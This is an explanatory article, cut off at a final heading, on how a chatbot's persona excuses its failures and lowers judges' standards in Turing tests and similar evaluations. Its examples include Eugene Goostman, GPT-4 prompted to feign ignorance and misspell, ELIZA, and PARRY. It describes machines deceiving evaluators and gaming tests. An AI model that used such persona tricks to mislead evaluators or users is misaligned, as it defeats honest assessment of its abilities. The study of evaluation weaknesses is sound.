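# How a system's persona lowers evaluators' standards in conversational tests

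## What is a conversational test, and what does it mean for a persona to lower its standard?

A conversational test is an evaluation in which a person judges a machine by talking with it, usually in typed messages. In the best known, the Turing test, the judge tries to tell a machine from a human. In others, people rate a chatbot on a scale or choose the better of two answers. Many of the systems tested this way play a character, or persona, with an age, an origin, a temperament and a way of writing. Judges adjust their expectations to the persona, and it lowers the standard when it leads them to expect less. A poor answer may then count less against the system, and a decent one more in its favor.

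In June 2014 the inventor Ray Kurzweil chatted with Eugene Goostman, a program that presents itself as a 13-year-old boy whose first language is not English. Kurzweil asked how many marbles a bowl would hold if it had two in it and he added two more. The program replied, "Not too many. But I can't tell you the exact number, I forgot it." It gave the same answer when he later asked about three boxes with two marbles in each. Adults do not forget the sum of two and two while typing a reply, so if the program had posed as an adult native speaker, the most likely explanation would be that it was a program that could not handle the question. From a 13-year-old with English as a second language, the same answer might be cheek, boredom or a half-understood question. A boy of that age can add two and two, but the persona makes it believable that he would not bother. Kurzweil printed the exchange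 in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014). He knew he was talking to a program and was not impressed, so the exchange illustrates how a persona can excuse a poor answer but does not show that any evaluator would accept the excuse. The organisers of the contest that Goostman had just entered had called its conversations unrestricted, but Kurzweil objected that playing a child with English as a second language is "effectively a restriction".

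### Turing's game and the figure of 70 per cent

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The man and woman sit in one room and the interrogator in another, and they communicate in type so that voices give nothing away. The interrogator tries to work out which of the two is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The standard for the machine is therefore how often a man pretending to be a woman misleads the interrogator.

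Turing did not make clear whether the machine, too, should pretend to be a woman. In one passage a man takes the woman's part, and in another Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. Most later versions ignore sex and have a machine and a person both claim to be human. But the impostor in the original game already plays a character. When the interrogator asks about his hair, he describes a shingled cut with strands about nine inches long.

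Turing also allowed the witness, his term for the party being questioned, some human weakness. In his specimen dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It also takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Neither reply would expose a machine that claimed to be an ordinary person. But the witness also solves a chess problem, so the interrogator can still test it on subjects other than poetry.

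The paper's most quoted numbers come from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly. Later readers turned this prediction into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools judges 30 per cent of the time in five minutes. *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) lists 30 per cent wrong identifications as the criterion for the tests Warwick and Shah held at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gave the same threshold when it reported Goostman's result there.

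Turing's text does not support that reading. The sentence is one of his predictions, next to a guess about how much storage the computers would have, and he goes on to defend the usefulness of conjectures. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the five minutes and the 70 per cent belong to a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not to the criterion. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time also does much better than chance, so Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the 30 per cent mark arbitrary and prefer 50 per cent, which is chance level. Turing described another version in 1952, with a jury of people who are not experts on machines and who each judge many times. The machine had to fool a "considerable portion" of them, but he gave no number.

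### Formats and their numbers

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and then says whether it is human. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges call a given kind of witness human. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, which took this form with five-minute chats and 500 participants, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had a pass rate of 54 per cent. Human witnesses reached only 67 per cent, so a machine's pass rate means little without the rate for real people facing the same judges. The pass rate also combines the judge's sensitivity, which is how well the judge tells humans from machines, with the judge's criterion, which is how readily the judge says "human" regardless of the witness. If judges call 80 per cent of machines and 80 per cent of people human, they cannot tell the two apart, and the machines' high score reflects the judges' readiness to say "human".

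A three-party test removes much of that ambiguity. The judge talks to a machine and a person and has to say which is which. The result is given as a win rate, the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why this format is harder on machines. The judge compares the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of one, and the judge knows that exactly one of the two is human, so cannot call both human. This matters for a persona because a lenient judge in a two-party test can accept a doubtful witness as human without rejecting anyone else, whereas accepting the machine in a three-party test means declaring a real person to be a machine.

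Some three-party tests don't force the choice. At the Royal Society, judges knew that each pair held one human and one machine, but they marked each partner separately as human, machine or unsure. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, also let judges stay undecided. It summarized the verdicts as an identification ratio, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones, divided by all answers. A ratio of 1 would mean perfect detection and 0 means chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which gives 0.03. When judges can answer "unsure", a good excuse may move them only from "machine" to "undecided", a change that the identification ratio captures and a win rate misses.

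Rating scales record more of the judge's opinion. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, needed a winner even if no program fooled anyone. Its first judges therefore ranked all the terminals from least to most human-like and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber describes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. By 2003 the judges were giving marks, from 1 for "definitely a machine" through 4 for "probably a human" to a top mark for "definitely a human". When the Royal Society judges classed a partner as a machine, they also scored its conversational ability from 0 to 100. A mean rating shows by how much one system beats another, but each judge still decides what counts as good, and good for whom. A program that seems to be a child and one that seems to be a professor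 may therefore both receive a 70 for different levels of performance.

In a pairwise vote, people compare two models' answers rather than judge whether a model is human. On an arena, a public website for comparing language models, a user asks two anonymous models a question, reads both answers and votes for the better one, using their own definition of "better". The site uses many such votes to compute a score for each model and ranks the models by score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

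### The ELIZA effect and the confederate effect

Judges in these tests make two opposite errors. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read humanity or intelligence into a simple program. It is named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, which imitated a psychotherapist by following a fairly small set of rules. The confederate effect is mistaking a human for a machine, and it takes its name from the Loebner contest's term for its hidden humans. Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, trace it to the first contest in 1991, where one confederate seemed to know too much about Shakespeare to be human.

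One judge in the 2003 contest made both errors. Judge 4 gave a program called Jabberwock a 4, "probably a human", and gave one of the two real people a 1, "definitely a machine". Shah and Henry later showed the transcripts to children and students. Of the 24 who read the Jabberwock conversation, 21 spotted the program. Of the 25 who read the conversation with the real man, only four agreed that he was a machine, one of them a child who explained that he "knows a lot". Nineteen of the 25 thought Judge 4 was the machine. So the errors were partly this judge's own, though the readers had up to twenty minutes with a finished text, while the judge had five minutes of live chat.

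Persona framing, the influence of a character on how a judge reads the same words, differs from both effects. The ELIZA effect is a general readiness to attribute understanding to any responsive program, so it can raise results for every persona, while the effect of persona framing changes with the character. In practice, the two are hard to distinguish from scores alone. In the 2026 three-party study, judges chose ELIZA over a real person in 23 per cent of rounds. Many picked it because it did not behave as they thought an AI would, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges were comparing ELIZA with their idea of how an AI behaves, so their choice was not simply gullibility.

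The confederate effect matters to personas because an ordinary adult has no excuse for slow or evasive answers. In the 2024 two-party test, one judge was completely certain that a human witness was an AI, citing the slow replies and the witness's refusal to name a specific place they grew up, and made no allowance for the evasion. In a three-party test, the machine also wins whenever a judge mistakes the human for the AI.

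### Four things a persona can do

A persona can raise a system's score by excusing its failures, lowering the expectations against which people rate its successes, improving its imitation of a human, or making it more likeable. Only excuses and lowered expectations lower the standard, if "standard" means how good a performance the judge requires before giving a particular verdict or mark.

An excuse is a feature of the persona that gives a failure a human explanation, so that the failure counts less against the system. With the marble answer, for example, the judge notices that something is wrong but attributes it to the boy's age or his English. Physics Today reported the same criticism in 2014, that the character of a Ukrainian boy masked odd responses.

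Lowered expectations can make a correct answer more impressive. In Kurzweil's conversation, the program correctly named Washington as the capital of the United States and added that every nerd knows it. A judge would give an American adult no credit for that answer, but a judge who believed they were talking to a foreign schoolboy might well think him bright. Psychologists call this a contrast effect: ratings rise when performance exceeds a low expectation and fall when it misses a high one. Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, a survey of 56 studies, report that overly humanised chatbots raise users' expectations and that this harms the interaction. A humble persona may not always help, however, because ratings can also move towards what the judge was led to expect. This is called an assimilation effect, and when it occurs, a modest introduction lowers the rating.

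A persona can improve a system's imitation of a person without making the judge more lenient. In 2024, Jones and Bergen prompted GPT-4 to be a young person who wrote very concisely, used slang, made occasional spelling errors and did not take the game too seriously. Without such instructions, language models tend to give themselves away by their tone, so a judge applying the same standard will find fewer faults in the new text. This differs from an excuse, which changes only how the judge reads the text.

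Likeability earns a persona another kind of credit. Chaves and Gerosa cite evidence that people prefer chatbots with a positive attitude and mood, and they list a sense of humour among the ways to give a chatbot a personality. An arena user who votes for a warm, funny answer over an equally accurate dry one is rewarding the model for being good company, without holding it to a lower standard. Real verdicts can combine credit for likeability with credit for imitating a human. One judge in the 2024 test was fully confident that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was human, because "He seems very down to earth and speaks naturally."

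Pretended ignorance can also serve different purposes, depending on how the system would otherwise have answered. Goostman's ignorance excused what the program could not do. A large language model knows more than any one person, so feigning ignorance makes its imitation more convincing. The 2024 prompt included an instruction not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen explains that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. The judges' reasons in the 2026 study fit this, since verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate.

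One could fairly object that a child persona doesn't lower the standard of a Turing test, because a 13-year-old is human and a judge who takes a program for one has made the very mistake the test counts. The objection succeeds if the aim is to learn whether people can spot machines online, since the leniency of judges is part of what is being measured. It is much weaker when someone uses the result as evidence of ability. Turing liked the question-and-answer method because it could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and we can infer far less from a pass if the persona makes failure reasonable in most of those fields. Shah (2006) suggested asking judges whether their partner was a normal adult, an adult with a linguistic impairment, a child or another agent, so that passing as a child would be a different result from passing as an adult. The Royal Society score sheets went some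 way towards this by letting judges who decided that a partner was human also record whether it seemed to be a native speaker, and whether it was a child, a teenager or an adult.

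## Why does a bad answer count for less when a child or a non-native speaker seems to give it?

A wrong answer is evidence of a machine only if machines give such answers more often than people do, and the strength of that evidence depends on which people the judge compares them with. Children and language learners misunderstand simple questions more often than fluent adults do, so a misunderstanding is weaker evidence of a machine when the speaker seems to be one of them. Allowing for this is reasonable up to a point. When judges go wrong, they have usually done so earlier, by accepting the persona without considering whether a person or a machine is more likely to present it.

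### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a witness is human. Suppose also that adult native speakers misunderstand a question 5 per cent of the time and machines 50 per cent of the time. These rates, like all the others in this example, are made up to show the arithmetic. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far the judge should move:

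odds of a human after the answer = odds before × (rate among humans ÷ rate among machines)

One misunderstanding multiplies the even odds by 5/50, giving odds of 1 to 10, or a 9 per cent chance that the witness is human. If the witness seems to be a child, and children misunderstand 25 per cent of the time, the multiplier becomes 25/50. The odds are then 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance that the witness is human. The machine has performed no better, but the judge is comparing it with a different kind of person.

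The gap grows with every further failure. After three misunderstandings, the odds that the supposed adult is human fall to 1 to 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, while the odds for the supposed child fall only to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. So a "child" who has failed three times still seems slightly more likely to be human than an "adult" who has failed once.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that for a given kind of witness, one failure doesn't change the probability of the next. This assumption is often false in real conversations. A bored child may ignore several questions in a row, and a program with a stock reply will use it again, as Goostman did when Kurzweil asked a second question about marbles. When failures cluster like this, the judge learns less from the second and third than from the first.

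The child persona also makes a good answer weaker evidence that the witness is human. When a supposed adult understands a question, the probability that the witness is human rises from 50 to 66 per cent, because adults understand 95 per cent of the time and machines 50. For a supposed child, it rises only to 60 per cent. Because good and bad answers are both less informative, the persona helps a program that fails often but does little for one that rarely fails.

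The way a witness presents itself is also evidence, which the judge has so far not used. Suppose that 5 per cent of human witnesses and 20 per cent of machines present themselves as such a child. The odds of a human then fall to 1 to 4 before the judge asks anything. One misunderstanding halves them to 1 to 8, which is an 11 per cent chance of a human, close to the 9 per cent for the adult. The table gives the chance of a human at each stage.

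| Misunderstandings so far | Adult native speaker | Child, character taken as given | Child, character weighed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| One | 9% | 33% | 11% |
| Three | 0.1% | 11% | 3% |

A judge cannot know how often machines and people claim to be 13, but can easily guess that the claim is more common among machines than 13-year-olds are among human witnesses. A human witness cannot choose to be 13, while a program's designer can pick any age and has a good reason to pick one that excuses mistakes. If a judge knows that the organisers recruited only adults as human witnesses, a claim to be 13 is almost enough to identify a machine. A rare character is suspicious only if machines adopt it more often than people have it, and the larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Very few people are left-handed beekeepers, but if machines claim to be left-handed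 beekeepers just as rarely, the claim doesn't help a judge tell the two apart. Psychologists call the wider habit of ignoring how common a category is base-rate neglect.

A judge who weighs the character properly will still be somewhat lenient, and should be. After three failures, the supposed child has a 3 per cent chance of being human, against 0.1 per cent for the adult, because a few of the witnesses really are children and children do fail. With these numbers, the excuse multiplies the odds of a human by five for a single failure, so machines would have to adopt the character five times as often as humans to cancel it exactly. For three failures, they would have to adopt it 125 times as often. A judge who ignores how rare real children are overstates the odds of a human by a factor of four at every stage. In percentage points, the error is largest before the first question, at 30 points,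 and shrinks to 8 after three failures.

### How listeners treat errors in a foreign accent

Experiments on listeners support the first half of this argument, that people expect more errors from some speakers and judge each error less harshly. The experiments do not test the second half, because the listeners had no reason to doubt that the speakers were what they seemed to be.

Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, played American listeners sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter had received anything. Literally, the candle received the daughter, so the answer is no, but a listener who assumes that the speaker dropped the word "to" will answer yes. Two men, an Israeli and a Canadian actor, recorded the sentences both with and without a strong foreign accent. The actor put on a Hindi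 accent, so his listeners were responding to a persona in the full sense.

The accent made listeners more charitable. Across three experiments with 840 listeners in all, they took 30 per cent of the Israeli's sentences of this type literally when he had an accent and 53 per cent when he did not. For the Canadian, the figures were 43 and about 62 per cent. Gibson and colleagues then repeated the experiments with 807 new listeners and added some sensible sentences from the same speakers, in case hearing only absurd ones had driven the result. The effect was smaller but persisted, at 39 against 51 per cent for the Israeli and 49 against 53 per cent for the Canadian. Mishearing does not explain the effect, because when another 480 people wrote down what the speakers said, they added or dropped a small word only about 6 per cent of the time, even for the accented sentences of this type.

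The explanation that Gibson and colleagues give has the same form as the worked example. A listener weighs how likely a speaker is to mean something against how likely the words are to come out garbled:

P(meant | heard) ∝ P(meant) × P(meant → heard)

The probability that a speaker meant one sentence when the listener heard another depends on how plausible the meaning is and how likely that meaning is to turn into the words the listener heard. A foreign accent raises the second probability, because listeners expect learners to drop and misplace words. The sensible reading then becomes a better explanation of the odd sentence.

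This charity had a limit. The accent made no reliable difference for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which listeners took literally around 90 per cent or more of the time, whoever spoke. A speaker who meant "The ball was kicked by the girl" would have to drop two words instead of one, and listeners evidently found that too much to put down to an accent. FORRT's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the basic effect, in which Chen and colleagues (2026) also found the leniency for speakers with language disorders. That matters for programs that play patients as well as for those that play foreigners.

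Brain recordings show a similar effect for grammar. Hanulíková, van Alphen and colleagues (2012), in *When One Person's Mistake Is Another's Standard Usage*, analysed recordings from 30 Dutch students as they listened to a native speaker and to a woman who spoke fluent Dutch with a Turkish accent. Some sentences contained grammatical gender errors that Turkish learners of Dutch often make, such as the wrong form of "the". The native speaker's errors produced a P600, an electrical response that researchers associate with repairing a faulty sentence, roughly a second after the word. The same errors from the Turkish speaker did not. But when either woman said that she had put "a thick evening" on her bed instead of a thick blanket, the listeners' brains reacted about equally.

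So the listeners tolerated the errors they expected of a foreigner, but not nonsense. A Spanish experiment, *Not all errors are the same*, found a difference even among grammatical errors. Listeners' brain responses to English-accented Spanish differed between gender errors, which English speakers commonly make, and number errors, which they do not.

A program's character therefore has to fit the failures it is supposed to excuse. A foreign origin can explain a misread question or a missing article, but it is a poor explanation for failing to add two and two. Goostman's mix of youth, foreign English and cheekiness excused several kinds of failure.

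Hanulíková and colleagues also found that people can still spot the errors they normally let pass. A separate group, told to press a button at any grammatical error, caught 93 per cent of the foreign speaker's errors and 97 per cent of the native speaker's. A judge in a Turing test is more like these listeners than like someone following a story, since the judge is looking for faults. If so, a persona works mainly by changing what the judge concludes from a bad answer after noticing it. In casual conversation, some faults may go unnoticed. In *Less detailed representation of non-native language*, people listening to a story were less able to notice a changed word when the storyteller was not a native speaker.

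Listeners also got used to individual speakers' errors. In the second half of the Dutch experiment, their response to gender errors had faded for the native speaker as well. A witness may therefore gain some tolerance by consistently making the same kind of mistake, without claiming to be foreign.

### Children

There is much less evidence about children. Adults clearly use a speaker's age when they interpret speech. Hanulíková and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which listeners' brains reacted more strongly to a word that did not fit the age, sex or social class they heard in the voice. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) mentions that a sentence about having a large tattoo comes across differently in a child's voice than in an adult's. Both findings concern what people expect a child to say, not whether they forgive a child's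 wrong answer.

*Flexible Expectations of Speaker Informativeness Shape Pragmatic Inference* addresses the question more directly. It names children and non-native speakers as groups whose lapses listeners might excuse because of what they already believe about those groups, but its two experiments compared only native and non-native speakers. The claim that a child persona excuses failures therefore rests partly on analogy with accents and partly on the ordinary experience of talking to children. I don't expect the analogy to fail, since children know less than adults, but the size of the effect is unknown.

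Expectations about age can also work against a program. If listeners react to a word that does not suit a child, a supposed 13-year-old who explains mortgage rates fluently should make them suspicious, even though an adult doing the same would not.

### "Good" for whom?

An excuse changes what a judge infers from a failure. Expectations about a group also change what people mean by words such as "good" and "clever". The psychologist Monica Biernat calls this shifting standards in an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. At 5 feet 11 inches, Michelle Obama is very tall for a woman, while Barack Obama, who is two inches taller, is just tall for a man. People compare a person with the group without saying so, and Biernat and her colleagues have found that they do the same when they judge leadership, income and competence.

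The effect shows up when researchers compare two kinds of judgment about the same person. In one of Biernat's examples, people called a female applicant for a chief-of-staff job more "competent" than an identical man but rated her skill lower on a more objective measure. In a Wall Street law firm, supervisors wrote more favourable comments about junior women than about junior men but gave the women lower scores on the numerical ratings that counted for promotion. On a mixed softball team, women got louder cheers for hitting a single but were more likely to be benched. Evaluators praised women relative to low expectations of women, but compared them with everyone when making decisions.

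If people treat a program's persona in the same way, a program posing as a foreign schoolboy should do well when judges rate its "conversational ability", because they can silently add "for a foreign schoolboy". It should do worse when they have to estimate how many of ten general-knowledge questions it would get right. The verdict "human" means the same thing for a child as for an adult, so shifting standards help explain generous ratings but not why a judge mistakes a program for a boy. That mistake needs another explanation, such as the excuse in the worked example.

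Biernat accepts that different standards are sometimes legitimate, as when teachers mark the work of second graders and college students. A second grader's top mark misleads nobody as long as people know it was given for second-grade work. But a chatbot's score is often reported without mentioning the character it played in the test.

### When a group label costs the speaker

Low expectations do not always help the speaker. Gibson and colleagues list earlier findings that people consider speakers with foreign accents less credible, educated, intelligent and employable than native speakers. In the best-known experiment on credibility, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010, *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*) asked 28 Americans to judge trivia such as "Ants don't sleep" by marking a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was at 7.59 centimetres for native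 speakers, 6.95 for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 for speakers with a heavy accent.

The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading statements the experimenter had written, so their beliefs about what foreigners know should not have affected their judgments. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that accented speech is harder to process and that people mistake this difficulty for a sign of falsehood. When they warned 27 other listeners about this effect, those listeners no longer judged statements in a mild accent to be less true, but they still did so for heavy accents.

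Later attempts to find the penalty have had mixed results. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, closely repeated a 2021 follow-up in which British listeners had rated statements in a Polish accent far less likely to be true. They played the original recordings to 216 listeners, and the average rating in every condition fell between 53 and 55 on a 100-point scale. But these listeners understood the Polish speakers well, so an accent that is hard to follow might still lower belief. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested 60 Italians with speakers from 16 countries and also found no effect on truth ratings, although a separate group rated the foreign speakers less favourably on social traits.

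Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci (2026) even found the opposite in *Compensation In Accent Perception*. The 137 adults in their study rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful because those speakers seemed warmer. *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak* (Kuyucu, 2025), the thesis behind that work, reports that listeners also rated the same speakers as less competent. Together, these experiments make it doubtful that an accent generally makes speakers less believable, while a lower opinion of their ability is more common.

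Listeners can hold that lower opinion and still be charitable towards errors. Gibson and colleagues suggest that both come from expecting mistakes, which leads listeners to repair an odd sentence and may also lead them to think less of the person who said it. An evaluator working out what a speaker meant will tend to be generous, but one deciding whether to rely on the speaker's facts, or comparing the speaker's ability with everyone else's, may be harsher.

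A persona that excuses bad answers helps a program in a Turing test, because a judge can find a witness ignorant, rude and not very bright and still call it human. The same persona would be a disadvantage in a test of whether people trust an assistant's advice.

### From speech to typed chat

Judges in most Turing tests read rather than listen, so the sound of an accent should not affect them, but they still have expectations about the speaker. *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers* (Fairchild and Papafragou, 2018) separated the effect of these expectations from the effect of sound by using written sentences. In the study, 114 American readers saw short biographies of two students, Emma from Boston and Yuqi from China. Both students had strong accents, and their biographies otherwise matched. The readers then rated how much sense each student's sentences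 made.

Some of the sentences were true but oddly weak, such as "Some people have noses with two nostrils", which suggests that other people's noses have a different number. Readers rated these sentences higher when they thought a non-native speaker had written them. A separate group of 60 people had rated the students as equally knowledgeable about the topics, so readers were apparently excusing the non-native speaker's choice of words rather than assuming she knew less about noses. In a second experiment, the leniency depended on how well readers thought the non-native speaker knew English. A program that claims to be a beginner but writes polished English may therefore lose this leniency.

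*Flexible Expectations of Speaker Informativeness Shape Pragmatic Inference* found this leniency in only some people. Puhacheuskaya (2025) found the opposite in a written experiment on metaphorical language, where readers thought all the sentences made less sense when they came from an immigrant with a strong accent. Readers also took longer over them, so knowing who the writer is can slow people down even when there is no accent to decipher. The two written experiments used different sentences and different characters, a college student in one and an immigrant in the other. Readers may forgive a specific lapse that a learner would plausibly make, while a label that calls up a less favourable stereotype may lower their opinion of everything the person writes.

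Written errors can have some of the same effect as an accent. Gibson and colleagues describe earlier research in which readers became more charitable towards implausible sentences when the surrounding sentences contained misspellings and missing or swapped words. They also describe a 1994 German experiment in which participants read the same sentences after hearing instructions from either a native speaker or an English speaker with an accent. Those who heard the accented speaker more often read ambiguous sentences as if the writer had used the most common word order, even when the grammar pointed to a rarer one.

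A chat differs from all these experiments because the judge can ask another question. A listener who hears one strange sentence has to interpret it as it stands, but a judge can rephrase the question in simpler words and see whether the supposed learner now understands. The judge can also compare messages, since they stay on the screen. But the judge has less evidence about whether the character is real, because a program can say in its first line that it is 13 and from Odessa, while the Canadian actor needed skill to sound Indian.

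## Why could psychiatrists not tell a program playing a paranoid patient from real patients?

The psychiatrists noticed that the program gave odd answers, but they could not tell from these which of two patients was the machine. Paranoid patients also dodge questions, change the subject and take offence, so a reply that missed the point could have come from either. The judges who knew about the program also had only transcripts and could not ask their own questions. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, and his colleagues built the program, called PARRY, in the early 1970s. They later tried a version that ignored everything the interviewer typed, and psychiatrists did no better at spotting it.

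### ELIZA's role as a therapist

Before PARRY played a patient, Weizenbaum's ELIZA played a therapist. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looked for key words in a typed sentence and used the rules attached to them to take the sentence apart and build a reply. The program had no information about the things its users mentioned, so Weizenbaum gave it the role of someone who can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a sister in Toledo and the therapist says "Tell me more about your sister", the patient hears an invitation to talk, not a sign that the therapist has never heard of Toledo. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes this role as a technical advantage, because the programmer did not have to store facts about the world.

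He also saw that users created much of the illusion themselves by crediting their partner with background knowledge and insight, which made its replies seem plausible, although he added that they would not defend the illusion "against all odds". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, quotes his later comparison with a cocktail party, where people keep up a conversation they do not fully follow by giving replies that seem to fit.

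A paranoid patient can be ignorant, irrelevant and rude in the same interview and still seem in character. A therapist can also seem ignorant, but is expected to listen, so a reply unrelated to the patient's last remark would look wrong.

### How PARRY worked

Colby wanted to explain paranoia, and he built PARRY to test his theory that paranoid people look for signs that others mean to humiliate them and act to prevent the shame. In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) specified in advance that the simulation would succeed if psychiatrists using a diagnostic interview could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's.

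The interviewer typed one sentence at a time in ordinary English. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...* that PARRY compared each sentence with stored word patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. The malevolent class covered insults, attempts at control and threats, including some things a psychiatrist might well say. "How is your sex life?" counted as an insult, and "You belong in a hospital" as an attempt at control.

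Three variables, fear, anger and mistrust, represented the patient's emotional state. Insults and attempts at control raised anger, threats raised fear, and a rise in either raised mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made sentence from one of several lists, depending on the kind of remark, the topics so far and the levels of the three variables. After an insult, with anger high and the other two moderate, it would use a list of counter-attacks such as "Do you know what you are doing?" Colby's group made two versions. The strong one had a delusion about the Mafia and its variables rose quickly, while the weak one only hinted at suspicion and reacted more slowly.

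If PARRY recognised no pattern in the interviewer's input, it asked about the interviewer's intentions ("What do you mean?"), continued the current topic or introduced a new one. A run of such replies from an ordinary adult would suggest that they were not following the conversation. But to a psychiatrist who already believes the speaker is paranoid, the replies look like suspicion and evasion, which are symptoms of the illness.

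### Interviewers who did not know about the program

Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia, using teletypes so that they could neither see nor hear the patient. Half interviewed PARRY first. Colby and Hilf did not tell them that one patient was a program, "to avoid the asking of irrelevant questions". This kept the interviews realistic, but irrelevant questions are also the most likely to expose a program that can talk only as a patient. According to *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter by Colby, some of the eight did suspect that the computer was doing more than passing on messages.

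The interviewers rated every reply for paranoia from 0 to 9 and explained their ratings aloud, including their ratings of replies that made no sense. One psychiatrist asked the strong version whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and it answered, "No one has any power over gangsters." The psychiatrist recognised a non sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. After an earlier reply that did not fit, the same psychiatrist remarked only that the question hadn't worked too well. The overall rating for the patient had already reached 9, and neither reply lowered it. The psychiatrist clearly noticed the non sequitur and used the diagnosis to excuse it. But the psychiatrist was not trying to decide whether the patient was human, and so had little reason to consider that the reply might have come from a machine.

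The human patients gave strange answers too. When a psychiatrist asked one man what would help him now, he said he was getting sleepy, and then that "the number one guy" always has four and five letters in his last name. Another psychiatrist who interviewed the same man thought one of his answers seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

*Validation* records that a colleague, Sylvia Weber, helped PARRY by correcting the interviewers' spelling and typing before their messages reached it, because small errors could easily disrupt the program. She did not edit its replies. The human side varied little, since there were only three patients and one of them took part six times.

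Colby's group first tested whether PARRY seemed paranoid. They sent transcripts to psychiatrists without mentioning a computer, and 33 returned ratings. These readers gave almost all zeros for paranoia to interviews with patients who were not paranoid, so using a teletype did not in itself make patients seem paranoid. The readers and the eight interviewers made 41 comparisons between PARRY and a paranoid patient. PARRY was rated more paranoid in 15, the patient in 20, and six were ties. Colby took the near balance as support for the model. However, psychiatrists rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid, so the near balance came partly from combining the two versions' results.

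### Judges who knew but could not ask

Colby and Hilf next sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model. Of the 41 who replied, 21 correctly identified the program. Since psychiatrists might not know what a program looks like, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. The psychiatrists were therefore right 51 per cent of the time and the computer scientists 48 per cent, though popular accounts often attribute the 48 per cent figure to the psychiatrists.

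Both results are close to chance, although the samples were small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from 35.9 to 66.5 per cent, so psychiatrists in general might have been right as often as two times in three. That calculation also treats every reply as independent, although all the judges read transcripts from the same few interviews.

Each judge had to choose between one human and one machine, as in a three-party test, but here the human had the same diagnosis that the machine was simulating. When a machine poses as a foreign teenager and the human is an ordinary adult, a judge can pick whoever makes more sense as the human. That method could have failed here, because the stranger transcript might have come from a very ill patient.

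### RANDOM-PARRY

Colby and Hilf then built RANDOM-PARRY, which had all of PARRY's sentences but chose among them at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. Colby and Hilf paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who said which was the machine, 34 were right and 35 wrong.

This result makes the earlier ones much less convincing. If judges had failed to spot PARRY because it responded to questions as a patient would, they should have found it easier to spot a program that did not respond to questions at all. Colby and Hilf (1975) themselves concluded in *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* that a test is "weak and nonchallenging" when even a random model can pass it. Colby (1975) argued in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that the test was weak because nobody had worked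 out how to recognise human behaviour over a teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human".

Colby's group had written all of RANDOM-PARRY's sentences to suit a paranoid patient, and each made sense by itself. Suitable sentences and a diagnosis were therefore enough to keep judges at chance, even when the answers had nothing to do with the questions. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby answered what he called a weighty criticism, that the canned replies alone made the program seem paranoid and his theory was unnecessary.

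### Rating separate qualities

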